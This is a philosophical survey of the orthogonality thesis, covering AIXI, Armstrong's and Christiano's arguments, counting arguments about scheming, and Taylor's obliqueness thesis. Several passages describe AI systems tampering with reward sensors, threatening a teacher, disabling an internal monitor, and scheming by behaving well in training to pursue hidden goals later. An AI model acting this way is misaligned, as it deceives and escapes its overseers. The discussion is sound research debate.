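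Elsewhere in the paper, Heylighen relies on something close to orthogonality. He says we needn't worry that AI will want to dominate us, because human-like reasoning does not imply a human-like desire for power. Natural selection gave us that desire, and it has not shaped AI in the same way (though he warns that this could change if AI systems competed to copy themselves). But natural selection also gave us sympathy. If machines can have our intelligence without our desire for power, we need a special reason to think they can't have it without our sympathy.

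### Pulling traits apart

Nobody can run a breeding experiment to see whether high intelligence is possible without social motivation. But Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015), in *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, ran a comparable experiment on much simpler traits to find out whether selection can separate two abilities that depend on the same genes.

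Their organisms were short computer programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed for processing time. Some could perform logic functions on pairs of binary digits. OR gives 1 if at least one digit is 1, AND gives 1 only if both are, and EQU gives 1 if the digits match. The researchers began with two ancestors that could perform EQU and several simpler functions. In both, deleting any instruction that OR needed also destroyed the ability to perform EQU. The same was true of AND in the second ancestor.

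The researchers rewarded one function with extra processing time and either left the other alone or punished it by taking processing time away. They did this for three pairs of functions, rewarding each member of the pair in turn, and ran every condition in 100 separate populations of 3,600 organisms. One set of populations served for two of the pairs, so there were 1,100 runs in total. The runs averaged about 11,000 generations for descendants of the first ancestor and about 2,800 for descendants of the second.

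| Ancestor | Rewarded function | Other function | Lost the other function when it went unpunished | Lost it when punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | EQU | OR | 3 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| First | OR | EQU | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Second | EQU | OR | 2 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Second | OR | EQU | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Second | EQU | AND | 1 of 100 | 47 of 100 |
| Second | AND | EQU | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

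The rows in which EQU is the other function are weak evidence about separation, because EQU disappeared even when it wasn't punished. In the rows where EQU earned the reward, every population lost OR and kept EQU when OR was punished. Without punishment, OR survived alongside EQU in 97 or 98 populations out of 100, and a biologist who saw only those populations might well infer that an organism can't perform EQU without OR.

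AND was much harder to remove. Only 47 populations lost it, and Ostrowski and colleagues could analyse how 46 of them did so. In 44, the decisive change was at one or two of the same four positions in the program. In 27, the loss took two mutations at once, which is almost 12 times as often as chance would predict. Most ways of destroying AND evidently also damaged EQU or something else the organism needed.

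The populations that evolved under this punishment nevertheless became better at EQU, performing it 343 times per reproductive cycle on average, compared with 261 where AND went unpunished. They were also fitter when the researchers moved them to the environment without the punishment. In that environment, most of the mutations that removed AND would have been harmful when they first occurred, so populations that had never faced the punishment usually kept a worse design.

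Human intelligence might depend on social motives in much the same way. If our ancestors' ability to plan grew out of their interest in each other, we would expect nearly all intelligent lineages to be social, and small changes that weakened the social motive to impair other abilities. A brilliant asocial mind could still be possible, and might even plan better than we do, although natural selection would rarely or never produce one.

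The experiment doesn't show that intelligence and social motivation are related in this way. EQU is a tiny task compared with planning, and it doesn't require an organism to report the result of AND as well. Other connections would have persisted however heavily they were penalized. For example, no population could have evolved to perform EQU correctly without answering 1 to a pair of 1s, because that answer is part of performing EQU. If caring about others were part of planning well in this sense, an asocial genius would be impossible. But finding that the two traits have always evolved together wouldn't show this, just as the 99 populations that kept AND didn't show that EQU required it. Those populations could change only through mutations that survived selection, whereas a programmer could directly write an organism that performs EQU without AND.

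## Proving possibility by specifying an agent

A programmer who writes an organism that performs EQU without AND doesn't need a theory of possibility to show that such an organism is possible, because anyone who doubts it can run the program. A defender of orthogonality could try something similar on a larger scale by specifying an intelligent agent, which means stating exactly how it gets from what it perceives to what it does.

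Specifying such an agent would be better evidence than imagining one. Someone who imagines a superintelligent paperclip maximiser stipulates that it has both traits and usually doesn't explain how its predictor works. A specification has to explain this and show how the intelligence and the goal fit together. It also gives critics something definite to check. Frege, for example, stated his theory of sets precisely enough for Russell to find a contradiction in it.

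The best-known specification is AIXI, a mathematical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. Stuart Armstrong's defence of orthogonality begins with it.

### How AIXI chooses an action

In each cycle of interaction with its environment, AIXI takes an action and then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. In chess, for example, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. AIXI tries to collect as much reward as it can over a fixed lifetime.

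The agent doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards. It discards the programs that conflict with what it has perceived and gives each remaining one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. A 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. This weighting is a version of Ockham's advice to prefer simpler explanations.

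The agent then works out how much reward each course of action would bring in each possible world. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) presents this as a choice between policies, which are rules for picking the next action given everything that has happened. If world *j* has probability *p*ⱼ, and policy *i* would collect reward *R*ᵢⱼ there, the policy's expected reward is Σ *p*ⱼ*R*ᵢⱼ. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected reward.

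Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole procedure into one line. With the variable that each operation ranges over in brackets, it is:

*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] Σ(*q*) 2^−ℓ(*q*)

- *k* is the current cycle, and *m* is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- *a*, *o* and *r* are the action, the observation and the reward in a cycle.
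- *q* is a program and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so 2^−ℓ(*q*) is its weight.
- The final Σ adds the weights of all the programs that would respond to the agent's actions with exactly this sequence of observations and rewards, when a computer that can run any program runs them.
- Each earlier Σ adds up the things the agent might perceive next, and each max picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent will see the result of one action before it takes the next.
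- "Arg max" means the action that gives the highest total, as opposed to the total itself.

The arithmetic is simple if the agent has only one action left. Suppose three programs fit everything it has seen, and it must press either a red or a blue button. The table gives the number of paperclips and staples each button would produce.

| Length of program | Weight | Paperclips, red | Paperclips, blue | Staples, red | Staples, blue |
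|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Weighted total | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If paperclips bring the reward, the agent presses blue, because 2 is greater than 1. If staples do, it presses red. (Dividing the weights by their sum, 7/16, would turn them into probabilities, but the same buttons would win.)

### Where the goal enters

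In Hutter's formula, the goal enters only through the rewards, so the programs and their weights are the same whether the agent pursues paperclips or staples. A designer who wants staples attaches a different device to the reward channel, and the agent learns from experience what the rewards depend on. The designer can also replace the sum in square brackets with a utility function that scores the agent's observations. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) claims to be the first work to do this rigorously for a general class of utility functions. AIXI is therefore like the planner in the stationery factory, but with its predictor specified too.

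AIXI is intelligent in the limited sense that no agent has a higher expected reward over all the worlds a computer could simulate, when those worlds are weighted as AIXI weights them. As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, it doesn't get the highest reward in every world. An agent that always presses red will beat it in a world that punishes everything else. Müller and Cannon could fairly reply that AIXI's intelligence is only instrumental. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a longer technical treatment of AIXI, starts from the idea that every task requiring intelligence amounts to maximising some expected utility, so it doesn't consider whether intelligence includes choosing what to maximise.

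Writing the agent down also exposes a conflict that we would probably miss if we only imagined it. A utility function that counts paperclips without limit looks harmless. But de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves that if an agent like this has an unbounded utility function, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. (He relies on several assumptions and admits that one may not be very plausible.)

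Suppose that for every positive whole number *n* there is a possible world with weight 2^−*n* in which a plan produces 4^*n* paperclips. That world adds 2^−*n* × 4^*n* = 2^*n* to the plan's score, so successive worlds add 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total grows without limit. If this happens for every plan, the agent can't tell which is best.

A designer can avoid this by scoring *N* paperclips as *N*/(*N* + 1), which increases with *N* but never reaches 1. Hutter's formula avoids it because the agent has a finite lifetime and a finite range of possible perceptions. An agent that counted happy people without limit would have the same difficulty, so the conflict doesn't support the hope that intelligence favours kindness.

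### What AIXI leaves out

Armstrong says we can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, and that AIXI will then pursue the goal. But an agent that pursues the signal doesn't necessarily want what the signal measures. Suppose a sensor on a conveyor belt sends AIXI one unit of reward for each paperclip that passes. AIXI could get more reward by making more paperclips, but also by sending the same paperclip round in a circle or tampering with the sensor. Hutter himself suggests that AIXI might manipulate or threaten a teacher to get more reward.

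Armstrong's earlier draft claimed that any *utility function* would work, whereas the published paper refers to reward signals and sets aside the problem of measuring goals. Even a utility function doesn't fully solve that problem if it scores only observations, because a sufficiently convincing film of paperclips would score as well as real ones. AIXI is therefore good evidence that high intelligence is compatible with a huge variety of goals about the agent's own perceptions, but weaker evidence about goals for the outside world.

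AIXI is also incomputable, so no computer could run it, however powerful. A computer could only produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, and it could never tell when it had done so. A scaled-down version limits the length and running time of the programs, but Hutter says that even this is intractable. A much cruder approximation has learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. It is a real agent that accepts different goals, but it is not superintelligent.

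Another limitation is that AIXI considers only computable worlds, and since AIXI is incomputable, none of those worlds contains it. It can't represent itself as part of its surroundings, and therefore can't reason properly about changes to its own workings. This matters because many critics expect a paperclip maximiser to give up its goal when it examines itself. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2025 extension that lets such agents reason about worlds containing agents like themselves.

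Arbital concedes that the simplest specifications leave out self-reflection, but points to later designs for agents that can reason about their successors and keep their goals. These designs all allow any utility function. As of early 2017, the most advanced ones needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. If a statement of size *n* takes 2^(2^*n*) steps, a statement of size 5 takes about 4 billion steps and one of size 10 takes about 10^308. A critic can still claim that these designs become practical only for some goals, but has to explain why they could be made faster for an agent that values kindness but not for one that values paperclips.

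Even so, we can't go straight from AIXI to a machine that could exist, and Armstrong offers a separate argument for that step.

### The super-agent and its successor

Armstrong asks us to imagine a super-agent like AIXI, with unlimited resources and a goal *G*, that has to design an AI capable of existing in our world. It would design whichever limited agent would best achieve *G*. This successor would be the intelligent real-world agent that the thesis requires. Armstrong says it doesn't matter that the super-agent is impossible, because if it could succeed in the thought experiment, the successor could exist.

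The last step is correct, but we don't know that the super-agent would succeed. It can choose only among the agents that are possible in our world. If all those that want paperclips are stupid, even a perfect designer couldn't build an intelligent one. The super-agent might also choose an agent with some other goal. Suppose the best available agent that wants paperclips would make a thousand of them, and an agent that loves solving engineering problems would make a million if its problems were all about paperclips. The super-agent would choose the engineer, which doesn't have the final goal *G*.

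Armstrong then lists what someone must accept if they think that no efficient real-world agent could have *G*:

- No efficient algorithm with goal *G* could exist in our world.
- A being with goal *G* and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
- A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and a thorough knowledge of AI.
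- A rich human society that was highly motivated to achieve *G* couldn't achieve it.
- Nor could any society of aliens.
- No pattern of reinforcement learning could train an efficient agent to pursue *G*.
- No evolutionary or environmental pressures could produce such an agent.

He allows for societies that would object to *G* on moral grounds. A powerful and truthful being might promise them great rewards for the design, threaten to destroy them if they fail, and assure them that nobody will ever use it.

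These claims all sound extraordinary, but Armstrong says that the later ones follow from the first and merely illustrate how strong it is. Any claim of impossibility has a similar list of consequences. According to physics, no heat engine working between 500 and 300 kelvin can turn half of the heat it takes in into work. It follows that a being of unlimited intelligence couldn't design one, that a society with a million years to try would fail, and that evolution could never produce one. These consequences sound startling too, but they are all true. The list therefore shows what denying orthogonality involves, but gives us little reason to think the denial is false.

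The fourth claim is different, because we have independent evidence about it. People have built cathedrals, dug canals and put men on the moon, and a society that badly wanted paperclips could surely make them. But someone who denies orthogonality can accept this, because the members of that society would still love their children and enjoy their dinners, and would want paperclips only for the sake of something else. The fourth claim follows from the first only if the society counts as an algorithm with the goal *G*, as Armstrong assumes. His informal test for having a goal is based only on outcomes, which makes this assumption easier to accept.

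### Incompleteness and convergence

Armstrong distinguishes two ways orthogonality could fail for the superintelligences that people might design. *Incompleteness* is the claim that none of them could have goals from certain large categories. *Convergence* is the much stronger claim that they would all have one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range of present human motives. Incompleteness would refute orthogonality, but an optimist who expects every superintelligence to be kind needs convergence to be true.

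Armstrong has a good argument against convergence. Suppose that a group of designers wants *G*, can build a superintelligence, and knows that superintelligences tend to drift towards some other goal. They will do everything they can to prevent this. Convergence requires that they fail for the vast majority of goals, even though a superintelligence with goal *G* is possible. It also requires that an agent can never improve itself step by step while keeping *G*. Armstrong also asks why, if designers can't control the result, their mistakes should all lead to the same few goals, when accidents might just as well produce a wider variety.

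He accepts that the argument is weaker against incompleteness, since it is more plausible that some kinds of goal are out of reach. His draft defined incompleteness as the claim that there are *some* goals no such superintelligence could have. Changing "some" to "large categories" makes incompleteness harder to establish. The change is sensible because he had already excluded goals that are too complex or that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

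Armstrong's most useful argument against both claims concerns oracles. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone carried out a certain plan. If we could build one, we could connect it to a human-level AI with goal *G*, which would ask about its options and choose the best. The combined system would be a superintelligence with goal *G*. Armstrong points out that any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions, and it would be odd if only agents with certain goals could use this ability.

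Unlike the list, this argument describes a way to build the agent. A critic can respond that an oracle has to decide what to investigate, which might require its own goals, or that it might refuse to help once it understood what the answers were for. But these are specific claims about how prediction works, which we could study.

### Are instrumental goals as easy as final ones?

A different objection is that bounded agents would do better with some final goals than others. An agent that wants resources for their own sake, for example, might always be better at getting them than one that wants them only to make paperclips. If only the most competent agents survive, none of them might be paperclip maximisers.

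Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, an entry that Yudkowsky edited, follows a paperclip maximiser's plans down to the smallest details. The agent must control matter to make paperclips, so it explores space. To do that it builds probes, which means gathering materials in one place, laying rails for a cart full of titanium and moving a lever upwards. At each step, it must avoid undermining the larger goals that step serves. An agent whose final goal is to hoard resources has to do almost exactly the same things. The hard work is designing the probes and factories, and that work differs little whether the final goal is hoarding or paperclips.

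As a rough estimate, if a plan has 25 levels and checking a step against each level takes the same amount of computation, adding paperclips as one more level increases the computation needed for checking by 4 per cent. In practice it should add less, because an agent laying rails rarely has to think about what the titanium is for.

The entry also compares this with chess, where a good program protects the queen when that helps it to win. Programmers have not found that the best program is a collection of competing parts, one always protecting the queen and another always trying to control the centre. This is fair evidence that a clever planner doesn't need to value its means for their own sake, at least in chess, where it is easy to tell who won.

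Some final goals may still take more resources to pursue than others. The entry describes an agent that wants people to flourish, and so must make sure that none of its own computations are sentient beings who might suffer. It might use 5 per cent more computing than an agent that hoards resources. But it would be right to do so, since an assistant that used less computing but hoarded resources and never gave them back would be of no use to it.

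### Does the paid agent's competence transfer?

The story of the aliens who pay a fortune for each paperclip is convincing evidence that the goal itself poses no special difficulty. But Arbital also claims that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can make them at least as well as you, or a superintelligent version of you, would if the aliens were paying.

But a person who accepts the aliens' offer keeps all her other motives. She may find metallurgy fascinating, want her colleagues to respect her and hate giving up on a problem. Those motives helped her learn what she knows, and they may keep her going through ten years of failed experiments. We can't infer from the analogy how competent she would be if her only motive were a desire for paperclips, and a critic might think that intelligence depends on the kinds of motive she would then lack.

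One answer is that she could do the same things for instrumental reasons. Another is to keep her motives the same and change her situation. Armstrong observes that someone with a gun to her head might take enormous care over filling in forms or assembling cars, though her final goal is just not to get shot. The gun changes what she does without changing her intelligence.

He suggests putting the gunman and the victim inside a single AI. The gunman can be a simple device that measures progress towards *G* and punishes the rest of the system if there isn't enough. The rest can be any human-level AI that values its own survival above everything. A gentler version replaces them with an employer and an employee, with an internal reward as the salary.

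In this design, competence clearly transfers, because we haven't removed anything that the intelligent part might need. But that part doesn't want paperclips. It has a reason to deceive or disable the device, and it will get better at this as it becomes more intelligent. The design therefore gives some support to the weak thesis at around the human level, if we attribute the goal to the system as a whole. It gives little support to the strong thesis, which says that a paperclip maximiser needs no such extra machinery.

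### Christiano's doubts about efficiency

Arbital's entry let readers record how confident they were in the thesis, and some chose 99 per cent. This started the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky about 95 and 50 per cent efficiency. Christiano (2015) asked what "arbitrarily powerful" agents meant. If they included a very stupid search with unlimited computing power, we wouldn't learn much about real machines from the thesis. If they had to be about as efficient as any rival, he wrote, "99% seems clearly crazy". Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't said 99 per cent lightly, and wondered whether they were talking about the same thing.

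Christiano thought the only robust argument for orthogonality was that *unbounded* agents probably have it. He found even that a bit dicey, and pointed out that it has no bearing on efficiency. In the discussion under the Arbital entry, he suggested several ways in which the stronger claim might fail:

- A powerful agent may contain many processes that tend to spread at the expense of its overall goal. Suppressing them takes constant effort, and an agent that simply wants to expand its own influence might need less of it.
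- Some useful algorithms may naturally optimise what the agent senses. Directing them at the outside world might always use up a fixed fraction of its resources.
- An agent may be unable to do its middle-sized tasks in a way that is independent of its goal. If so, the goal has to be present throughout the system, and a complicated goal takes up more room than a simple one.

The last suggestion directly challenges the titanium cart story's assumption that an agent can lay rails without thinking much about why. These possibilities are all guesses, as he admitted. His main point was that nobody understands such systems well enough to be 99 per cent sure. This seems right, and it applies equally to anyone who is sure that the strong thesis is false.

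He also thought that if orthogonality failed, human values were more likely than paperclips to be at a disadvantage. Human values are complicated and concern much more than what an agent senses, so most plausible failures would be bad news.

How bad depends on the size of the disadvantage. Christiano imagines two projects racing to take over the world, each with a productivity that varies randomly, typically by a factor of two. If one project has relative efficiency *e*, its chance of winning is

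Φ(ln *e* / (√2 × ln 2))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a certain value. At 95 per cent efficiency the chance is about 48 per cent, which is his own figure. At 50 per cent efficiency it would be 24 per cent, and at 10 per cent only about 1 per cent. He called a loss of 5 per cent regrettable but far from catastrophic. He was more worried that people would guess that a method was 10 per cent as efficient as its rival when the true figure was 0.0001 per cent.

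### Designing for any goal and switching between goals

Some of the apparent evidence against orthogonality concerns a different property. *orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that we can construct an AI for any goal, from orthogonality at run time, which means that a single AI can switch between arbitrary goals while it is operating. In symbols, with "serves" short for "pursues effectively":

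- In design: ∀*G* ◇∃*x* (*x* serves *G*)
- At run time: ◇∃*x* ∀*G* (*x* serves *G* whenever someone gives it *G*)

A planner with a separate predictor can switch goals easily, but it has to work out the consequences of its options every time it chooses, which takes a lot of computation. Many trained systems avoid this by learning directly which actions lead to high reward. They are faster, but what they have learned may be useless for a different reward. Some learn only the facts about the world that affect the reward they were trained on, and they can't recover the rest later.

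Taxi drivers face a similar choice. A driver with a map can find any address, but has to stop and plan the route. A driver who has memorised the way to the station gets there without planning, but is lost if a passenger asks for the hospital. Another driver could have memorised the way to the hospital instead. For each destination there could be a fast driver, even if no driver is fast for all of them.

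So if a trained system performs badly after its goal changes, that is evidence against orthogonality at run time but not against Bostrom's thesis. The post's author agreed with a reader that the distinction belonged in the main text, and looked for another name for the run-time property, such as "well factoredness". Another reader suggested that large models trained on human writing have a limited form of this property, since they can pursue any goal that a person might plausibly have.

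The distinction affects some arguments for the thesis. Training a machine with one goal until it is highly capable and then replacing the goal works only if the machine keeps its abilities after the change. If it doesn't, engineers who want a highly capable paperclip maximiser will have to train it to make paperclips from the start, and it will have to gain its abilities by learning about paperclips.

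## From what is possible to what should be expected

Suppose engineers can make a highly capable agent with any goal, provided they train each one from scratch. The orthogonality thesis would then be true, but we couldn't tell from it how often each goal will occur or which one the next machine will have.

Suppose two factories each receive 1,000 machines. A quarter are clever and want paperclips, a quarter are clever and want staples, and the other half are dull and split equally between the same two goals. The first factory tests the machines on sorting parcels, which has nothing to do with either goal, and keeps 90 per cent of the clever machines and 10 per cent of the dull ones. The second factory leaves each machine alone with a coil of wire and keeps those that make plenty of paperclips. Among the machines that want paperclips, 90 per cent of the clever ones and 10 per cent of the dull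 ones pass. Only 2 per cent of the machines that want staples pass, by accident.

| Machine | Kept by the first factory | Share | Kept by the second factory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever, wants paperclips | 225 | 45% | 225 | 87% |
| Clever, wants staples | 225 | 45% | 5 | 2% |
| Dull, wants paperclips | 25 | 5% | 25 | 10% |
| Dull, wants staples | 25 | 5% | 5 | 2% |

Both factories make machines of all four kinds, so every pairing is possible. But half of the clever machines from the first factory want staples, compared with 1 in 46 from the second. A possible pairing can have almost any probability, including one too small to worry about.

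### Counting goals

Some arguments about AI try to infer which goals are likely by counting the possible ones. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a typical example: a superintelligent AI will have one of a vast number of possible goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with our survival. So unless training selects strongly for those goals, the AI will probably have a goal that gets us killed.

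This argument uses proportions within a space to show that strange goals are likely, whereas the million-bit argument used the size of a space to show that at least one strange mind exists. Proportions require a measure, which is a rule that gives a size to each set of goals. Counting the goals won't work, because there are infinitely many on each side. For every whole number *n*, there is a goal of making *n* paperclips at any cost, and another of making *n* paperclips without hurting anyone.

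Bertrand's paradox shows how much a probability depends on the measure. The problem is to find how likely a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the same circle.

- If we choose the two end points at random, the probability is 1/3.
- If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, the probability is 1/2.
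- If we choose a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the chord, the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats all its options as equally likely, and we can't say which answer is right until we know how somebody will draw the chord. Similarly, we can't say which goals to expect an AI to have until we know how training works.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defines a "randomly generated" goal precisely. The probabilities assigned to goals have to be symmetric, so that loving paperclips and hating staples is exactly as likely as the reverse, and regular, so that they don't exclude any range of goals. The orthogonality thesis gives some support to regularity, since it rules out few goals, but none to symmetry. The paper introduces both conditions to represent ignorance about an agent's goals, not to describe what training produces.

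### Belrose and Pope's criticism

The best-known dispute about counting concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can later pursue its own goals. In a report, Joe Carlsmith argued that a model needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward honestly, whereas a schemer could earn it with almost any long-term goal. In that sense there are "more" schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

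In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody. A neural network that has learned genuine patterns must give fairly specific answers to problems it hasn't seen, while one that has only memorised its training examples can answer new problems in any way. There are "more" networks of the second kind, so a counting argument would lead us to expect training to produce them, which it usually doesn't.

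One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers. Researchers trained the network on 992 of these pairs. The number of functions that get all 992 right is about 430 million digits long, and almost all of those functions give nonsense for other sums. The network still learned to add pairs outside its training set.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent the bad functions. By rewarding a network for failing on new examples, they produced versions that were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53 per cent on a test where guessing would score 50. These versions were close, in the space of possible weights, to a normally trained network that scored 98.5 per cent. Ordinary training does not produce these bad networks, even though they lie near the path it follows.

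Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which tells us to treat outcomes as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. A die could come to rest at any angle, but it almost never ends up on a corner. They also doubt that goals are the right things to count. On the view they call goal realism, a goal stored somewhere inside a system explains its behaviour. They prefer to say that a system learns many habits suited to different situations, and that "goal" is our label for a pattern in what it does. If they are right, choosing a goal at random and asking how the system would behave gets the explanation backwards.

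They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent. This seems much too confident. Refuting an argument for scheming removes one reason to expect it, but a figure that low requires evidence that training actively avoids producing schemers, and they only briefly sketch such evidence.

### Can a better measure save the argument?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied beneath their essay that they should have counted the programs or weight settings that produce a behaviour, rather than the behaviours themselves. Suppose an endless tape is filled with random bits and run as a program. A program that needs only the first *n* bits takes up a share 2^−*n* of all possible tapes, because the remaining bits can be anything. This favours short programs, as AIXI's weights do. If we count this way, we should expect networks to learn simple patterns instead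 of memorising, which is what we observe.

Hubinger thinks schemers may still be more likely than aligned models. Suppose an aligned goal takes 10 bits to specify. A schemer needs some long-term goal. Suppose the instruction "pursue the long-term goal described next" takes 8 bits and describing the goal takes 6 more.

| Goal | Bits that must have particular values | Share of tapes |
|---|---|---|
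| The aligned goal | 10 | 1/1,024 |
| One particular schemer's goal | 14 | 1/16,384 |
| All 64 schemers' goals together | 8 | 1/256 |

Each schemer is one-sixteenth as likely as the aligned system, but the schemers together are four times as likely. But this result depends on the 8 bits. If that part took 12 bits, the aligned goal would be four times as likely as all the schemers together. Hubinger accepts that one could dispute the 8-bit figure. Belrose also objected that favouring short programs isn't indifference, and that neural networks are nothing like random tapes.

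Another commenter asked what counting the possible goals adds once we weight them by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. He mentioned a program trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the far right of the level. The program learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training games, the program learned to collect it, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted those games.

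A defender of the counting argument can point out that a schemer isn't like that program. If the clever machines that want staples guess what the second factory is testing, they can make paperclips until they leave. They would then pass as often as the ones that want paperclips, and we would learn nothing from the test about the goals of clever machines. This is probably the best reply to the parody, since a test on new examples does expose a network that has memorised its old ones. But the reply assumes that training produces machines that already have goals of their own and understand that someone is testing them, which is part of what the argument was supposed to show.

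Carlsmith replied that we sometimes have to spread our confidence over many possibilities. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, we shouldn't be 50 per cent sure that the murderer is Mortimer P. Snodgrass. This seems right, and it makes counting a reasonable place to start when we know very little. But we do know something about how people train AI systems, so we shouldn't rely on counting alone.

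One reader of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* suggested counting all the ways to set the weights in a huge network. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, and presumably only a tiny fraction of those would be friendly. The author replied that, of all the possible DNA strings that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most would produce shapeless lumps of brain. Yet most such animals on Earth have legs, because natural selection favoured them. We don't know how hard it would be to find a training process that favours sparing humanity as reliably as evolution favoured legs.

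### No guarantee

In arguments about danger, the orthogonality thesis is used more modestly, to deny that intelligence guarantees good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* combines this point with the claim that it is hard to give an agent the values we want, or at least hard to be sure we have done so before we use the agent. If most goals would also lead an agent to seek power, we shouldn't be *extremely* confident that a new and very capable agent won't do so. This is much weaker than claiming that it probably will. The author is unsure whether aligning such agents will be difficult.

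The thesis doesn't undermine reassurances based on how engineers built and tested a particular system. We have to judge any such reassurance on its own merits.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor thinks some pairings of goal and intelligence are more natural than others. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, she rejects both strong orthogonality and what she calls diagonality, the view that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She doubts that agents generally divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that don't depend on it, as defenders of strong orthogonality can picture them. She thinks much of what we call an agent's values changes as the agent becomes more intelligent, but not always towards the same result.

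One of her reasons is that goals depend on an ontology, an agent's account of what exists. An agent that learns more physics may have to revise that account, and the things it cared about may not appear in the new version. She compares this to having a map of a house and finding that the house has more rooms than you thought, connected in different ways. You have to stretch the old map to keep using it, and physics doesn't determine which way of stretching it is best. An agent that thinks roughly as we do can naturally care about paperclips, but they may be an awkward category for one that thinks in terms of quantum fields.

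Another reason is that an agent's choices don't settle what it believes and wants. Suppose one plan makes 6 paperclips if it rains and none otherwise, and another makes 4 if it stays dry and none otherwise. One machine thinks the probability of rain is 1/2 and values all paperclips equally. A second thinks the probability is 2/3 but values paperclips made in the rain half as much. Both machines would choose the first plan.

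| Machine | Value of the first plan | Value of the second plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 × 6 = 3 | 1/2 × 4 = 2 |
| Second | 2/3 × 3 = 2 | 1/3 × 4 = 4/3 |

Both machines choose the first plan. They will also agree on every other choice of this kind, because the second machine's values are always two-thirds of the first's. Taylor argues that if we can move part of a belief into a value in this way, and intelligence clearly affects beliefs, it would be surprising if values were entirely independent of intelligence.

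She admits this argument is weaker than some of her others. If it rains on half of all days, the first machine's beliefs about rain are more accurate, so we can sometimes tell which part is the belief. The argument is more convincing for beliefs that no evidence could test.

Taylor also uses logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a kind of betting market. Its probabilities become more consistent as it runs, but different versions can settle on different probabilities for an undecidable statement, one that nobody can prove or disprove. Even in this precise case, there doesn't seem to be a fixed part that we could separate from the rest and treat as the method's "values". The probabilities for undecidable statements don't qualify, because it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable, and the method keeps adjusting those probabilities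 too.

Taylor's critics mainly reply that none of this counts against the weak thesis. One commenter argues that some path of learning should lead an arbitrarily intelligent agent to any coherent goal that it can state in terms close to how the world really is. Taylor questions the weak thesis but doesn't claim to have refuted it. Her own rough argument against diagonality is that things like paperclip maximisers seem possible and coherent.

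Another commenter says that aligning AI matters as much as ever unless all mature superintelligences end up with the same values. Taylor disagrees because she thinks people have less influence over the result than they suppose, and that no superintelligence could share existing human values exactly. But if human values have to be adapted to fit a superintelligence's picture of the world, people still have good reason to care how they are adapted.

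### Would competition eliminate paperclip maximisers?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) goes further than Taylor and claims that the changes have a direction. The essay distinguishes two claims:

- Logical orthogonality: somewhere in the space of possible minds there is a brilliant paperclip maximiser.
- Empirical orthogonality: if AI systems really go through training, competition and self-modification, arbitrary and stupid goals remain a plausible final result.

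It accepts the first and rejects the second. Following the philosopher Nick Land, it predicts that the agents most likely to survive are those that value intelligence itself, along with keeping their options open and understanding more of the world. It doesn't expect such agents to be kind to us.

The essay's main argument is that caring about paperclips puts the maximiser at a disadvantage. As its science advances, it must keep translating "paperclip" into new terms, go on treating the goal as final after learning that it was an accident of training, and refuse changes that would make it more competitive. A rival that values intelligence for its own sake doesn't have to do any of this. The essay also argues from the human case that we shouldn't expect a superintelligence to keep a narrow, rigid goal. Evolution gave our ancestors an urge to explore the next valley and a desire for status,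 and some of their descendants study the early universe or pursue chess even when it ruins their lives. Our goals became broader as our understanding grew.

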